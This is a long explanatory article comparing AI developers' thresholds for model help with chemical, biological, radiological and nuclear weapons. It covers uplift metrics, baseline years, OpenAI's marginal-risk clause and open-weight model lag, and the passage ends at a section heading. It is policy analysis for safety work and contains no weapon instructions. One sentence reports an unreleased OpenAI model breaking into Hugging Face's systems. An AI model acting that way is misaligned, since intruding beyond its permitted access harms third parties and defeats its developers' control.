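# Thresholds for AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the comparison with CDC Category A agents

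## What a CBRN threshold is and where the idea came from

An AI model that can explain laboratory science to a student can, in principle, explain it to someone who wants a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Since 2023, several AI developers have therefore published capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before they treated such help as a serious danger and protected the model accordingly. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote two of the earliest sets. OpenAI describes its highest biological threshold partly by comparison with Category A agents, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives top priority in preparing for attacks and outbreaks.

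The thresholds apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Which models count changes as the technology advances, and also depends on who defines the term. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet new laws, adopts the legal definitions of California and the European Union, including their cut-offs for the computing power used in training. The company's older internal policy has no such cut-off.

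"Safeguard" loosely means any measure meant to prevent harmful use of a capable model. Anthropic's online record of policy changes (2026) includes an October 2024 plan with several layers: limits on who gets what access, automatic classifiers that check questions and answers as the model produces them, slower monitoring after the fact, and a procedure for responding when someone gets around the other layers. Companies usually list security controls separately. These protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, because a thief with a copy could run the model outside the company's monitoring.

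### The conditional form

Every threshold of this kind is the condition in an if-then rule. If a model can do X, then the developer must have protections Y in place before releasing it or continuing to build it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for biology and chemistry. The lower threshold, High, concerns help for people with basic training who want to make known weapons. When a model reaches it, OpenAI must have strong security controls around the model during development and strong safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company can use it. The upper threshold, Critical, concerns new weapons or automated production. At that level, the protections must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI had not yet worked out what protections would be sufficient for Critical when it wrote the framework, so the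 framework requires it to halt further development until it has.

The "if" half is met when a model has a given ability, even if nobody has misused it. OpenAI's reason, given in a footnote, is that a company facing a new risk may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. Past incidents are a poor guide to such harms, so companies have to test what the model can do instead.

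OpenAI applied a threshold of this kind in July 2025, when it launched a model that could browse the web and run code by itself. In the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, the safety document published with the model, the company announced that it would treat the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry, "activating the associated safeguards". Three months earlier, it had written in its *Preparedness Framework* that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology, with or without safeguards, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that would be.

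OpenAI first put the Critical level to real use in August 2026, in cybersecurity. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached Critical for cyberattacks. At that level, as at Critical in biology, the company is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate protections. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet a stricter set of security requirements and continued the rest. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI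 says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any part of its development over safety concerns.

Whether this honoured the framework depends on how one reads "until". On a strict reading, all further work on the model must stop while OpenAI settles what a Critical standard is, but OpenAI continued some training of Astra. On a generous reading, the restriction ends as soon as OpenAI has specified protections it considers sufficient, and it announced stricter controls in the same post as the finding. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold, and by November it had launched two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) lists both as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI can therefore still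 develop and release a model rated Critical if it has sufficient protections, and it decides for itself what is sufficient.

### From a proposal to company policy

OpenAI credits the idea to METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. By OpenAI's account, METR first proposed what it called Responsible Scaling Policies. Under such a policy, a developer may keep scaling up its models as long as its protections keep pace. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Within weeks, OpenAI announced a team called Preparedness and an accompanying framework in a statement for the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park that November. On 18 December, OpenAI published the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which it described as a "living document". In August 2026, OpenAI said it had wanted a guide to what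 it would do as dangerous abilities emerged, and had written one well before its models came near them.

In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were voluntary. They promised to publish frameworks that say at what point a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. This extended a practice that two companies had already adopted to a large part of the industry. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In a progress report written for that meeting, OpenAI (2025) presented its Preparedness Framework as its way of managing frontier risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies that companies had published. Among the features they share, it lists commitments to halt development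 if a worrying ability appears before the protections are ready. METR also warns that each policy takes its own approach to risk. Laws in California and the European Union have since added further duties.

After a year under its first policy, Anthropic reviewed its record and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months because it thought rushing made the tests worse. The policy had also asked for tests with a safety buffer, so that a model would trigger a warning some way before it became dangerous. Anthropic conceded that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that its techniques at the time could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It judged the risk to be minimal for the moment but allowed that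 numerical predictions might become necessary later.

### The texts in force

Anthropic has revised its policy often. Version 2.0 took effect in October 2024, and version 2.1, in March 2025, added a CBRN threshold for helping moderately resourced states with their weapons programmes. Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Under it, Anthropic publishes roadmaps of its safety goals and "Risk Reports" that estimate the risk from all the models it has released. Three smaller revisions followed that spring. In the first, Anthropic made explicit that it can still pause development when the policy does not require it to. The last, version 3.3, took effect on 26 May 2026 and changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. It was still the latest version Anthropic listed at the beginning of July 2026.

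OpenAI's position is less clear, because the company has announced a change that it does not seem to have made yet. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework came out on 15 April 2025. On 18 August 2026, after the Astra finding and a separate incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the press reported that OpenAI would not keep the framework in its existing form. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI considered the framework a poor fit for the systems it was now building. In a milder statement that day, OpenAI undertook to "evolve" the framework and called for a broader approach that would build on the current one and extend beyond it.

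OpenAI has kept using the old text since then. The September announcement about Astra applies the Critical threshold and links to the 2025 update. Later that month, OpenAI mentioned in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for the documentation it wants before large training runs, but it didn't say whether this was the promised revision. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still sorts OpenAI's biological tests into those for High and those for Critical. No successor appears to have come out by early December 2026, so Version 2, of April 2025, is the current text.

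OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May as an addition to the Preparedness Framework, which it wrote "remains the foundation" of its approach. The two documents use different labels, which can mislead anyone who reads only one of them. For biology and chemistry, Tier 2 and Tier 3 in the newer document repeat the Preparedness Framework's definitions of High and Critical almost word for word.

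### Why biology comes first

Most of the published testing for CBRN risk is about biology. In another footnote to its framework, OpenAI promises safeguards against both chemical and biological threats, but it gives priority to biological tests and uses their results as the indicator for both because biological threats have the higher potential severity. The argument depends on contagion, since a chemical agent harms the people it reaches, while some diseases spread from the first victims to people who were nowhere near the attack. OpenAI's description of the Critical threshold says that a new agent with high mortality and easy transmission could kill millions of people, with few defences available to society.

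This is a reasonable use of limited testing effort, but it means that OpenAI largely infers its rating of a model for chemical weapons from how the model performs in biology. The inference is sound as long as the two abilities rise together. That seems likely for general-purpose models that learn from the whole of the scientific literature, but a biology test cannot confirm it. The GPT-6.2 card continues this practice. Its heading is "Biological and Chemical Capabilities", but the labels of both main groups of tests under it, for High and for Critical, include "biological" and not "chemical".

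### Why nuclear and radiological threats stand apart

OpenAI leaves nuclear and radiological weapons out of its Tracked Categories, the areas in which it sets thresholds and tests each major model. It lists them as a Research Category, which means it studies the risk but has not set a High or Critical level for it. Nuclear weapons are a severe threat, so severity alone cannot explain which risks get thresholds.

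A risk must pass five tests to become a Tracked Category. There must be a plausible path from the model to severe harm, and a way to measure the model's progress along it. The harm must be severe, and it must be new, meaning that the same people could not have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy once it has begun. OpenAI does not say which of these tests nuclear and radiological threats fail, but its reasons for treating nuclear weapons separately, given in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, suggest the first two. Building a working weapon takes a lot of expertise, much of it classified, as well as fissile material and specialised equipment that are hard to get. Those physical barriers make it less plausible that a model's help would lead to a finished weapon. The secrecy makes measurement harder, because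 a company cannot fully study the question, or even check whether a model's answers are right, outside a classified setting.

These reasons fit nuclear weapons better than radiological ones, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. OpenAI gives no separate argument for radiological weapons, but it does define the two concerns differently. The radiological concern is that a model could meaningfully enable someone to create a radiological threat, while the nuclear concern is that it could enable or greatly speed up the development of, or access to, a nuclear threat without detection. If a model shows either ability, OpenAI plans to strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government.

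The label "CBRN" therefore covers more kinds of weapon than the thresholds themselves do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* groups all four kinds into one risk category, but defines that category's two upper tiers only in terms of biological and chemical threats. Anthropic's wording has narrowed similarly. It described the threshold it added in March 2025 as covering CBRN development, and the one it revised in May 2026 as covering chemical and biological weapons.

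## What counts as uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. A model that correctly answers a hard question about viruses gives no uplift to a virologist who already knew the answer, and very little to a student who would have found it in a textbook ten minutes later. Evaluators therefore cannot measure uplift from a model's answers alone. They also have to decide who the model is helping, what that person would have used instead, and what counts as achieving more.

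OpenAI's High threshold requires that a model give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to someone with basic technical training. "Counterfactual" means compared with what would have happened without the model, and OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI doesn't specify a unit for measuring the assistance or a number for how much is "meaningful".

The choice of person matters because the same model can help two people by very different amounts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* places a model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts" in Tier 1, the lowest tier. An explanation that saves an expert an afternoon might get a beginner past a point where they would have given up, and enough help of that kind puts the model in Tier 2.

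A tester could measure uplift by how many people finish a task, how long they take, what they spend or how good the result is. A model might improve one of these without improving the others, for example by halving the working time of people who would have succeeded anyway. The chance of success is the simplest measure to reason about, and researchers can estimate it in trials where some people work with a model and others without.

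### Absolute and relative uplift

Call the chance of success without the model p0 and the chance with it p1. Absolute uplift is the difference, p1 − p0, in percentage points. Relative uplift is the ratio, p1 / p0. With invented numbers for two groups of people:

| | Without the model (p0) | With the model (p1) | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3 times |
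| Skilled people | 30% | 90% | 60 points | 3 times |

The model leads to two more successes per hundred beginners and sixty more per hundred skilled people, yet a headline that it "triples the chance of success" would be true of both groups.

The ratio has other awkward properties. A chance can't go above 100%, so the ratio can't go above 1 / p0. The skilled group starts at 30%, so even a model that guaranteed success would give them a relative uplift of only about 3.3. If a company drew its line at a fivefold increase, no model could cross it for that group. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, which can easily happen in a small trial of a hard task, the estimate of p0 is zero and the ratio is undefined. The ratio also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. Failures fall from 99% to 97% among the beginners, a cut of about 2%, and from 70% to 10% among the skilled, a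 cut of about 86%. The two groups have the same relative uplift in success but very different relative cuts in failure, while the absolute difference is the same size whichever way one counts.

Still, the ratio is useful when a test covers only part of a project. Suppose a project succeeds only if one step goes well and everything else does too, and suppose the model helps with that step alone. If the chance of getting through the step rises from 30% to 90%, and the chance that everything else goes well is 5%, the chance of overall success rises from 1.5% to 4.5%. The ratio is three in both cases, but the 60-point gain on the step has shrunk to 3 points on the project. A tester who reports the absolute gain on a single step, as if it were the gain on the whole, will overstate the danger a great deal. (This assumes that doing well at the step doesn't change the odds on the rest, which may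 not be true in practice.)

Neither figure is yet a measure of harm. Expected harm also depends on how many people try, N, and on how bad a success would be, S:

expected harm = N × p × S

If the model changes only p, the extra harm is N × S × (p1 − p0), so the absolute difference matters. If a thousand beginners and only ten skilled people try, the model adds twenty successes among the beginners and six among the skilled, although the skilled get thirty times the absolute uplift. If a skilled person's success also does ten times as much damage, the skilled group accounts for more of the extra harm, with sixty units against the beginners' twenty.

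The model may also change N. If people hear that a model can help and another thousand beginners decide to try, successes in that group go from ten (1% of 1,000) to sixty (3% of 2,000), an increase of fifty instead of twenty. Capability tests give evidence about p, but not about how many people want to make a weapon or how many more would want to if it looked easier. OpenAI describes the risk behind its High threshold as a greater "likelihood and frequency" of attacks, which depends on both p and N.

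Another problem with setting a threshold as a ratio is that it moves when the baseline risk changes. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, criticised Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, on this ground in *Responsible Scaling* (2024). Anthropic had tentatively placed one of its higher safety levels at the point where AI became the primary source of risk in a major area such as biological weapons. The critics took this to mean that the risk from AI misuse would have to equal the risk from everything else. If advances in biotechnology raised the non-AI risk to 10% a year, AI could add nearly another 10% before reaching the threshold. If better controls lowered the non-AI risk, a model could cross the threshold without becoming more dangerous. The critics also worried that less scrupulous companies would pick whichever estimate of the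 baseline suited them.

They proposed an absolute limit instead, like those that regulators use for industrial accidents. The most lenient limit they cited for events that kill a thousand people or more was one in 10,000 a year. They also cited an estimate that, without AI, the risk of a biological weapons disaster of that size is more than 1% a year, so an AI risk that matched this baseline would be at least a hundred times the limit. The criticism is fair, but an absolute limit is hard to apply. Anderson-Samways and colleagues concede that very low probabilities are difficult to measure, and no trial of a few hundred people could distinguish a risk of one in 10,000 a year from one in a million. An absolute limit also still requires a baseline because, as they say in a footnote, it applies to risk above what would have existed without AI.

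### Which baseline

OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. OpenAI doesn't separately justify the year, which it also uses to test whether a risk is new. The baseline seems meant to compare a world with frontier models to one without them.

A fixed baseline year has the big advantage of showing how small gains add up. Suppose each new model raises a beginner's chance of success by four percentage points over the model before it. If developers compared each release only with its predecessor, no single gain would look alarming, but a comparison with 2021 would show a gain of twenty points by the fifth model and forty by the tenth.

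The disadvantage is that the comparison gets more hypothetical every year, because nobody can recruit participants from 2021. Testers can forbid a comparison group to use AI, but those people have had years to learn from chatbots, and the web they search now contains a lot of text written by models. OpenAI's wording is also ambiguous. A person using a model in 2026 also has five more years of scientific papers and ordinary software. In a comparison with 2021, any difference those make counts as uplift from the model, unless the tester takes them away.

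The choice of baseline year can determine whether a threshold is met. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi noted that OpenAI uses a different baseline year elsewhere in its framework. The High threshold for AI self-improvement compares the productivity of OpenAI's researchers with their own productivity in 2024. Thezvi argued in spring 2025 that, with a 2021 baseline, the same models would already have put OpenAI very close to that threshold.

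Uplift can also be measured against the present internet, meaning whatever a person can find today with a search engine and some patience. This is much easier to test against than the internet of a fixed year. But the present internet includes AI models that anyone can download, so a tester has to say whether those count. Leaving them out gives a baseline close to the 2021 one, with a few years of ordinary progress added, while including them makes the test, in effect, a comparison with other companies' models.

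OpenAI's newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mixes dated and undated baselines. It puts a model in Tier 1 if it gives "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", with no date. Tier 2 compares the model with the tools of 2021, but the example beside that definition refers, again without a date, to information that a non-specialist would struggle to get "via open internet or manuals". In 2021 these baselines would have been much the same. Today a model could fit both tiers if it gives help that the public can now get elsewhere but couldn't in 2021. The sensible reading is that the higher tier applies, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

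The hard case is a new model that is only as good as one already free to download. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a beginner's chance of success is 2% with the tools of 2021, 4% with today's internet but no AI, and 20% with either the best downloadable model or the new one. The new model's uplift is 18 percentage points over the 2021 tools, 16 over the internet without AI, and zero over the downloadable model. As ratios, these are 10, 5 and 1.

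All three figures are correct, but they bear on different decisions. The 18 points are a reason to worry about models of this kind and to fund defences against what they make possible. The zero is relevant to whether this particular release makes things worse. A company deciding whether to launch will naturally use the zero, but its rivals can do the same, and once one model at a given level is out, every later model at that level counts as harmless by that measure.

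The zero is also a little too low in practice. Running a very large model takes expensive hardware and some technical skill, which people don't need to use a company's website. An unprotected model on a popular website would therefore reach people who would never have set up the downloadable one, and could raise N even if it were no more capable.

OpenAI considered both kinds of comparison in deciding to release gpt-oss, a model that anyone has been able to download since August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology, to see what a determined misuser might get out of it, and then compared it with other companies' downloadable models and with models available only through a company's service. This version did worse than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI rated below High for biological risk. That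 result is evidence of how dangerous the model is, regardless of what others have released. The comparison with other downloadable models is evidence of what the release would add. A developer can pass one of these tests and fail the other, so it matters which one it relies on.

### The marginal-risk clause

OpenAI uses the 2021 baseline to rate a model. It then considers what other companies have released when deciding how much protection the model needs.

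Under the heading "Marginal risk", OpenAI considers what happens if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. The release might raise the overall danger so much that OpenAI's own precautions achieve less than before. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. The rating of OpenAI's model does not change, because it is measured against the tools available in 2021, and another developer's release does not alter that baseline.

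The case for the clause is that safeguards sometimes block or delay legitimate scientists, whether or not they prevent any attacks. If a would-be attacker whom OpenAI turns away can get the same help from a free download, the safeguards prevent much less harm but inconvenience scientists just as much. Thezvi, who is generally critical of the framework, also thinks the clause creates good incentives, provided everyone can agree on what counts as a dangerous capability. A company gains less from a reckless release if its competitors may follow, and OpenAI would be publicly pointing out that the company had acted irresponsibly.

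The objection to the clause is that standards will slide, because it makes an easy excuse, as thezvi points out, especially when the competitor is well behind. High covers a wide range, from a model that has just crossed the threshold to one just short of Critical. As OpenAI wrote the clause, a rival's model at the bottom of that range could justify weaker safeguards on an OpenAI model near the top, even though the rival's model gives people far less help. Two companies could also each accuse the other of being the reckless one.

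OpenAI answers with its conditions, the last of which it wrote expressly "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". On paper this works quite well between two companies that both adopt the clause, because each would have to be more protective than the other, and they can't both be. But if one had stricter refusals and the other stricter checks on who its customers are, each could sincerely believe it was more protective. Thezvi suggests requiring that the company's own model be no more capable than the rival's, that its protections include everything the rival does and more, and that a trusted third party check both. He also suggests that OpenAI name the other company and explain what it did. These changes would deal with most of the objection but make the clause much harder to use.

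The public announcement is probably the strongest of the current conditions. OpenAI judges whether overall risk would rise, and it does so when the rival's model is already out, so it will tend to conclude that the risk would not rise much. Staying above the rival's level is easy if the rival has hardly any safeguards. But publicly admitting that it is lowering its own requirements would be uncomfortable for OpenAI in any circumstances.

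OpenAI could get around even that condition when it reviews a model before launch. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's leaders, judges whether the model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI lists "baseline risk from other deployments" among the factors the group weighs, meaning what other companies' models above the threshold already make possible and how well those companies protect them. The marginal-risk clause involves much the same consideration, but here OpenAI does not commit to announcing it. If the group concluded that a safeguard was less necessary because of a rival's model, outsiders might learn of it only from whatever reasoning OpenAI chose to publish with the launch.

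### How far behind the downloadable models are

The rival model most likely to trigger the clause is an open-weight one, meaning that its developer publishes the weights so that anyone can run it on their own machines. A company can add safeguards to a model it hosts, or withdraw it, but it can't recall weights that people have already copied. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that the effectiveness of safeguards is harder to guarantee once the weights are public. In a threshold system, one developer's decision to publish weights can therefore permanently change the baseline for everyone else.

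Open-weight models are now months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Both estimates cover only publicly available models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

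Neither index tests biology, and the gap between open-weight and closed models varies by subject. In July the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its overall ability on a par with that of a closed model from December 2025, about six months earlier, and its ability in cyberattacks on a par with that of one from February, about four months earlier. Britain's AISI also found a four-month gap for GLM-5.2 on 70 narrow cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests. By October the gap in cyber had apparently widened again, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers a newer model, GLM-5.3, and uses a different index, so some of that change may come from the method. Since the estimate for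 cyber, a well-studied subject, can move between four and seven months within half a year, it would be a mistake to assume that the gap in biology is three months.

Governments have published much less about biology. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American assessment of an earlier Moonshot model, covers only cyber. The assessment of GLM-5.2 includes a biology test, but it measures the model's safeguards. CAISI asked the model sensitive biological questions and recorded how often it answered and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models in the comparison and less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI states that the test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a model that gave long, confident and wrong answers would score as badly as one that gave correct ones, even though only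 correct answers would be uplift.

The same document has some indirect evidence. On a public set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 got about 91% right, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and four points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a harder set of science problems with short written answers, it scored about five points below both. Its general scientific knowledge is close to that of recent closed models, so its biology is probably fairly close too. But general science questions don't measure how much the model would help a person with basic training do something they otherwise couldn't.

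No government or independent group appears to have published a test of a leading open-weight model's biological capability against a threshold like OpenAI's by early December 2026. This is a serious gap, because such a model may well have reached that threshold already. OpenAI first applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent, in July 2025. Among open-weight models, GLM-5.2 matches the overall ability of a closed model released five months later, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger still. If biological ability has kept pace with general ability, people can already download a model that OpenAI would have to treat as High if it had built it.

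OpenAI could not invoke its marginal-risk clause based on that "if", because it has promised rigorous confirmation. It would need to test the rival model's biological capabilities, which it could do without the rival's permission if the model is open-weight. CAISI, for example, tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers.

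## The lower threshold: helping people with basic training make known weapons

Other companies have thresholds similar to OpenAI's High threshold. All of them describe roughly the same danger, in which someone with a little scientific training but no special expertise succeeds in making an existing kind of weapon because a model helped. But the wording differs enough that two companies could agree on every test result for the same model and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

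### The definitions

A model reaches High when it gives a "novice" meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls this level Tier 2. It also describes the tier below and gives examples of what a model can do at each level.

OpenAI's examples of Tier 1 help include collecting public information, finding relevant papers and giving general information that only an expert could act on. They even include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and troubleshooting of common failures. At Tier 2 the information is accurate, fits the person's situation and resembles what a specialist would tell them, and the troubleshooting works. The tiers therefore differ less in how detailed an answer is than in whether someone with basic training could succeed with it. That is a sensible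 place to draw the line, since long and precise instructions are of little use to a person who can't tell what went wrong. It also means that the detail of a model's answers isn't enough to place it in a tier.

Tier 1 also includes a model that "lowers barriers to experts", and OpenAI doesn't limit how far the barriers can fall. A model that gave specialists a great deal of help with known weapons, but was no use to novices, would apparently stay in the lowest tier. Yet skilled people can gain far more from a model than beginners do, as in the last section's invented example, though OpenAI may think specialists are few and mostly capable already.

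Anthropic's equivalent used to be called CBRN-3, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. The rewrite of February 2026 replaced it with a threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, known as CB-1, although the policy doesn't use that label. The current wording is in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The threshold still covers the same kind of help to the same people, but it is narrower because it no longer includes radiological and nuclear weapons and requires the weapon to have "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

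Anthropic also changed what it commits to do when a model crosses this threshold. The earlier policy committed the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. For CB-1, the two differ little. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections and expects to meet the industry recommendation continuously, but it doesn't guarantee this because attackers adapt.

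Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its version CBRN uplift level 1. A model reaches it by giving "low to medium resourced actors" uplift in certain reference scenarios, "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Google measures this against a world without generative AI. The definition covers all four kinds of weapon and describes people by their resources instead of their training. It is also based on expected harm, whereas OpenAI's is based on whether someone manages to make a known weapon.

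In April 2026 Google added a lower step, the Tracked Capability Level, for models that create a material risk of CBRN attacks causing "significant but not severe" harm. Before releasing a model at either level outside the company, Google must put protections in place and assess the remaining risk. At the higher level it must also make a safety case, a structured argument that the protections have made the severe risk acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the new step an improvement. The step does require Google to act before a model reaches the higher level, but it adds a second boundary, between "significant" and "severe" harm, and the framework defines neither word.

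Four other developers published comparable thresholds in 2025. Amazon set its threshold at expert-level, interactive instruction that would let a non-specialist reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon, and compared the model with other publicly available research and tools. Microsoft considered whether a model would give significant uplift to someone trying to develop and deploy such a weapon, and graded models from low to critical. Meta distinguished a model that gives significant help towards a catastrophic scenario from one that would uniquely make the scenario possible, and reserved its strictest response for the second. xAI required its models to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted requests. This threshold is far more precise than the others, but it measures how often a model refuses, so a very capable model with good refusals would pass.

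The current definitions of the three developers with the most detailed thresholds compare as follows.

| Threshold | Actor | Type of weapon | Degree of help | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, or Tier 2 | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful" help that enables the person to create the threat | Tools available in 2021 |
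| Anthropic CB-1 | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree | Non-novel chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | "Significantly help" create or obtain, and deploy | None stated |
| Google CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Any CBRN weapon in the reference scenarios | Uplift that results in additional expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |

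### Who counts as a novice

OpenAI uses "novice" to mean someone with a basic, relevant background, but news reports have tended to take the word in its ordinary sense of a beginner. When OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its upcoming models might reach High, Fortune (2025) wrote that they could enable people with "no scientific background" to create dangerous agents.

The difference affects when the safeguards begin. A complete beginner needs more help with a difficult project than someone with laboratory training does. The magazine's version, a threshold for complete beginners, sounds more alarming but would be a weaker rule, because OpenAI could release a more capable model before the High safeguards applied.

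A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it enables a biology graduate to make a known biological threat, even if a school leaver using the same model would fail. OpenAI requires only that the model help people who already have basic training.

Anthropic would probably agree in this case, but it might not if the graduate had studied something else. Its example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, which covers a software engineer as well as a microbiologist. OpenAI asks for a *relevant* background. A model that helps the microbiologist but not the software engineer has therefore reached OpenAI's threshold, but it has reached Anthropic's only if helping some of the people with such degrees is enough, which Anthropic doesn't specify. Anthropic also counts groups, whose members can make up for each other's weaknesses,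 so a model that couldn't help any one member succeed alone might still help the group succeed.

Google's definition could lead to a different classification. A specialist working alone with little money has low resources, so help to that person can count towards Google's threshold but would leave the model in OpenAI's Tier 1. A well-funded group of beginners might fall outside Google's definition and inside OpenAI's. Both cases are unusual, but a tester recruiting volunteers has to know whether to select them by education or by budget. Even if the tester selects by education, "basic" could mean one laboratory course or a finished degree.

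The choice of actor also affects which protections developers consider necessary. Google recommends only a moderate level of security for models at its threshold, partly because the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal its weights. Anthropic reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it decided that its security standard for CBRN-3 need not stop sophisticated insiders. It thought the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a general method of bypassing the safeguards than from theft. Both arguments would fail if the main beneficiaries were well-funded organisations.

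### How much help is enough

OpenAI's definition sets the size of the help only with the word "meaningful", and Anthropic's only with "significantly". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 text, points out that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. If ten thousand novices tried, that would be one success or ten thousand.

The threshold can't plausibly be set at one novice in ten thousand or at every novice. No trial of realistic size could detect the first, and a model would be dangerous long before it helped everybody succeed. But two careful evaluators could still choose 1% and 30%, and the definition gives no way to choose between them. Amazon's word "reliably" suggests a higher rate, which isn't obviously safer. A model that helped one person in twenty succeed would be unreliable, but it would still produce ten successes among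 two hundred people who tried.

Elsewhere in its policy, OpenAI defines High in general as a capability that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. On that reading, help is meaningful if it significantly raises the risk of an attack. This usefully rules out help that impresses a tester but doesn't improve anyone's chances of success. It doesn't set a numerical threshold, though, because "significantly" is as open to interpretation as "meaningful".

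Google uses neither word, but "additional expected harm at severe scale" has two possible meanings, and they are far apart. Suppose, for illustration, that severe means a thousand deaths, and that a model raises the chance of one such attack from 1% to 1.1%. The added expected harm is

0.001 × 1,000 = 1 death

If "at severe scale" describes the attack, the model meets the definition because it has made a severe event slightly more likely, but so would almost any useful model. If the phrase describes what the model adds, this model falls short by a factor of a thousand, and some very dangerous models would fall short too. Google presumably means something in between, and admits that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

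A model might halve the working time of people who would have finished anyway, without enabling anyone else to succeed. Under a literal reading of OpenAI's definition, this model hasn't reached High, because it hasn't *enabled* anyone. But it could still contribute to a harm OpenAI says it wants to prevent, more frequent attacks, because people who finish in half the time can try twice as often.

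Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" more easily covers a model that only saves people time, just as accounting software significantly helps people who could have done their accounts on paper. Whether such a model met Google's threshold would depend on whether the saved time led to more harm. Meta's two levels would have separated the cases, placing a model that only speeds people up below one that makes the outcome possible.

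In practice, a model may rarely save time only for people who would have succeeded anyway. Long projects fail partly because people run out of money or patience, so a model that halves the time will probably help a few people finish who would otherwise have given up. A tester who records only how long successful participants took would miss this effect.

### What makes a threat "known"

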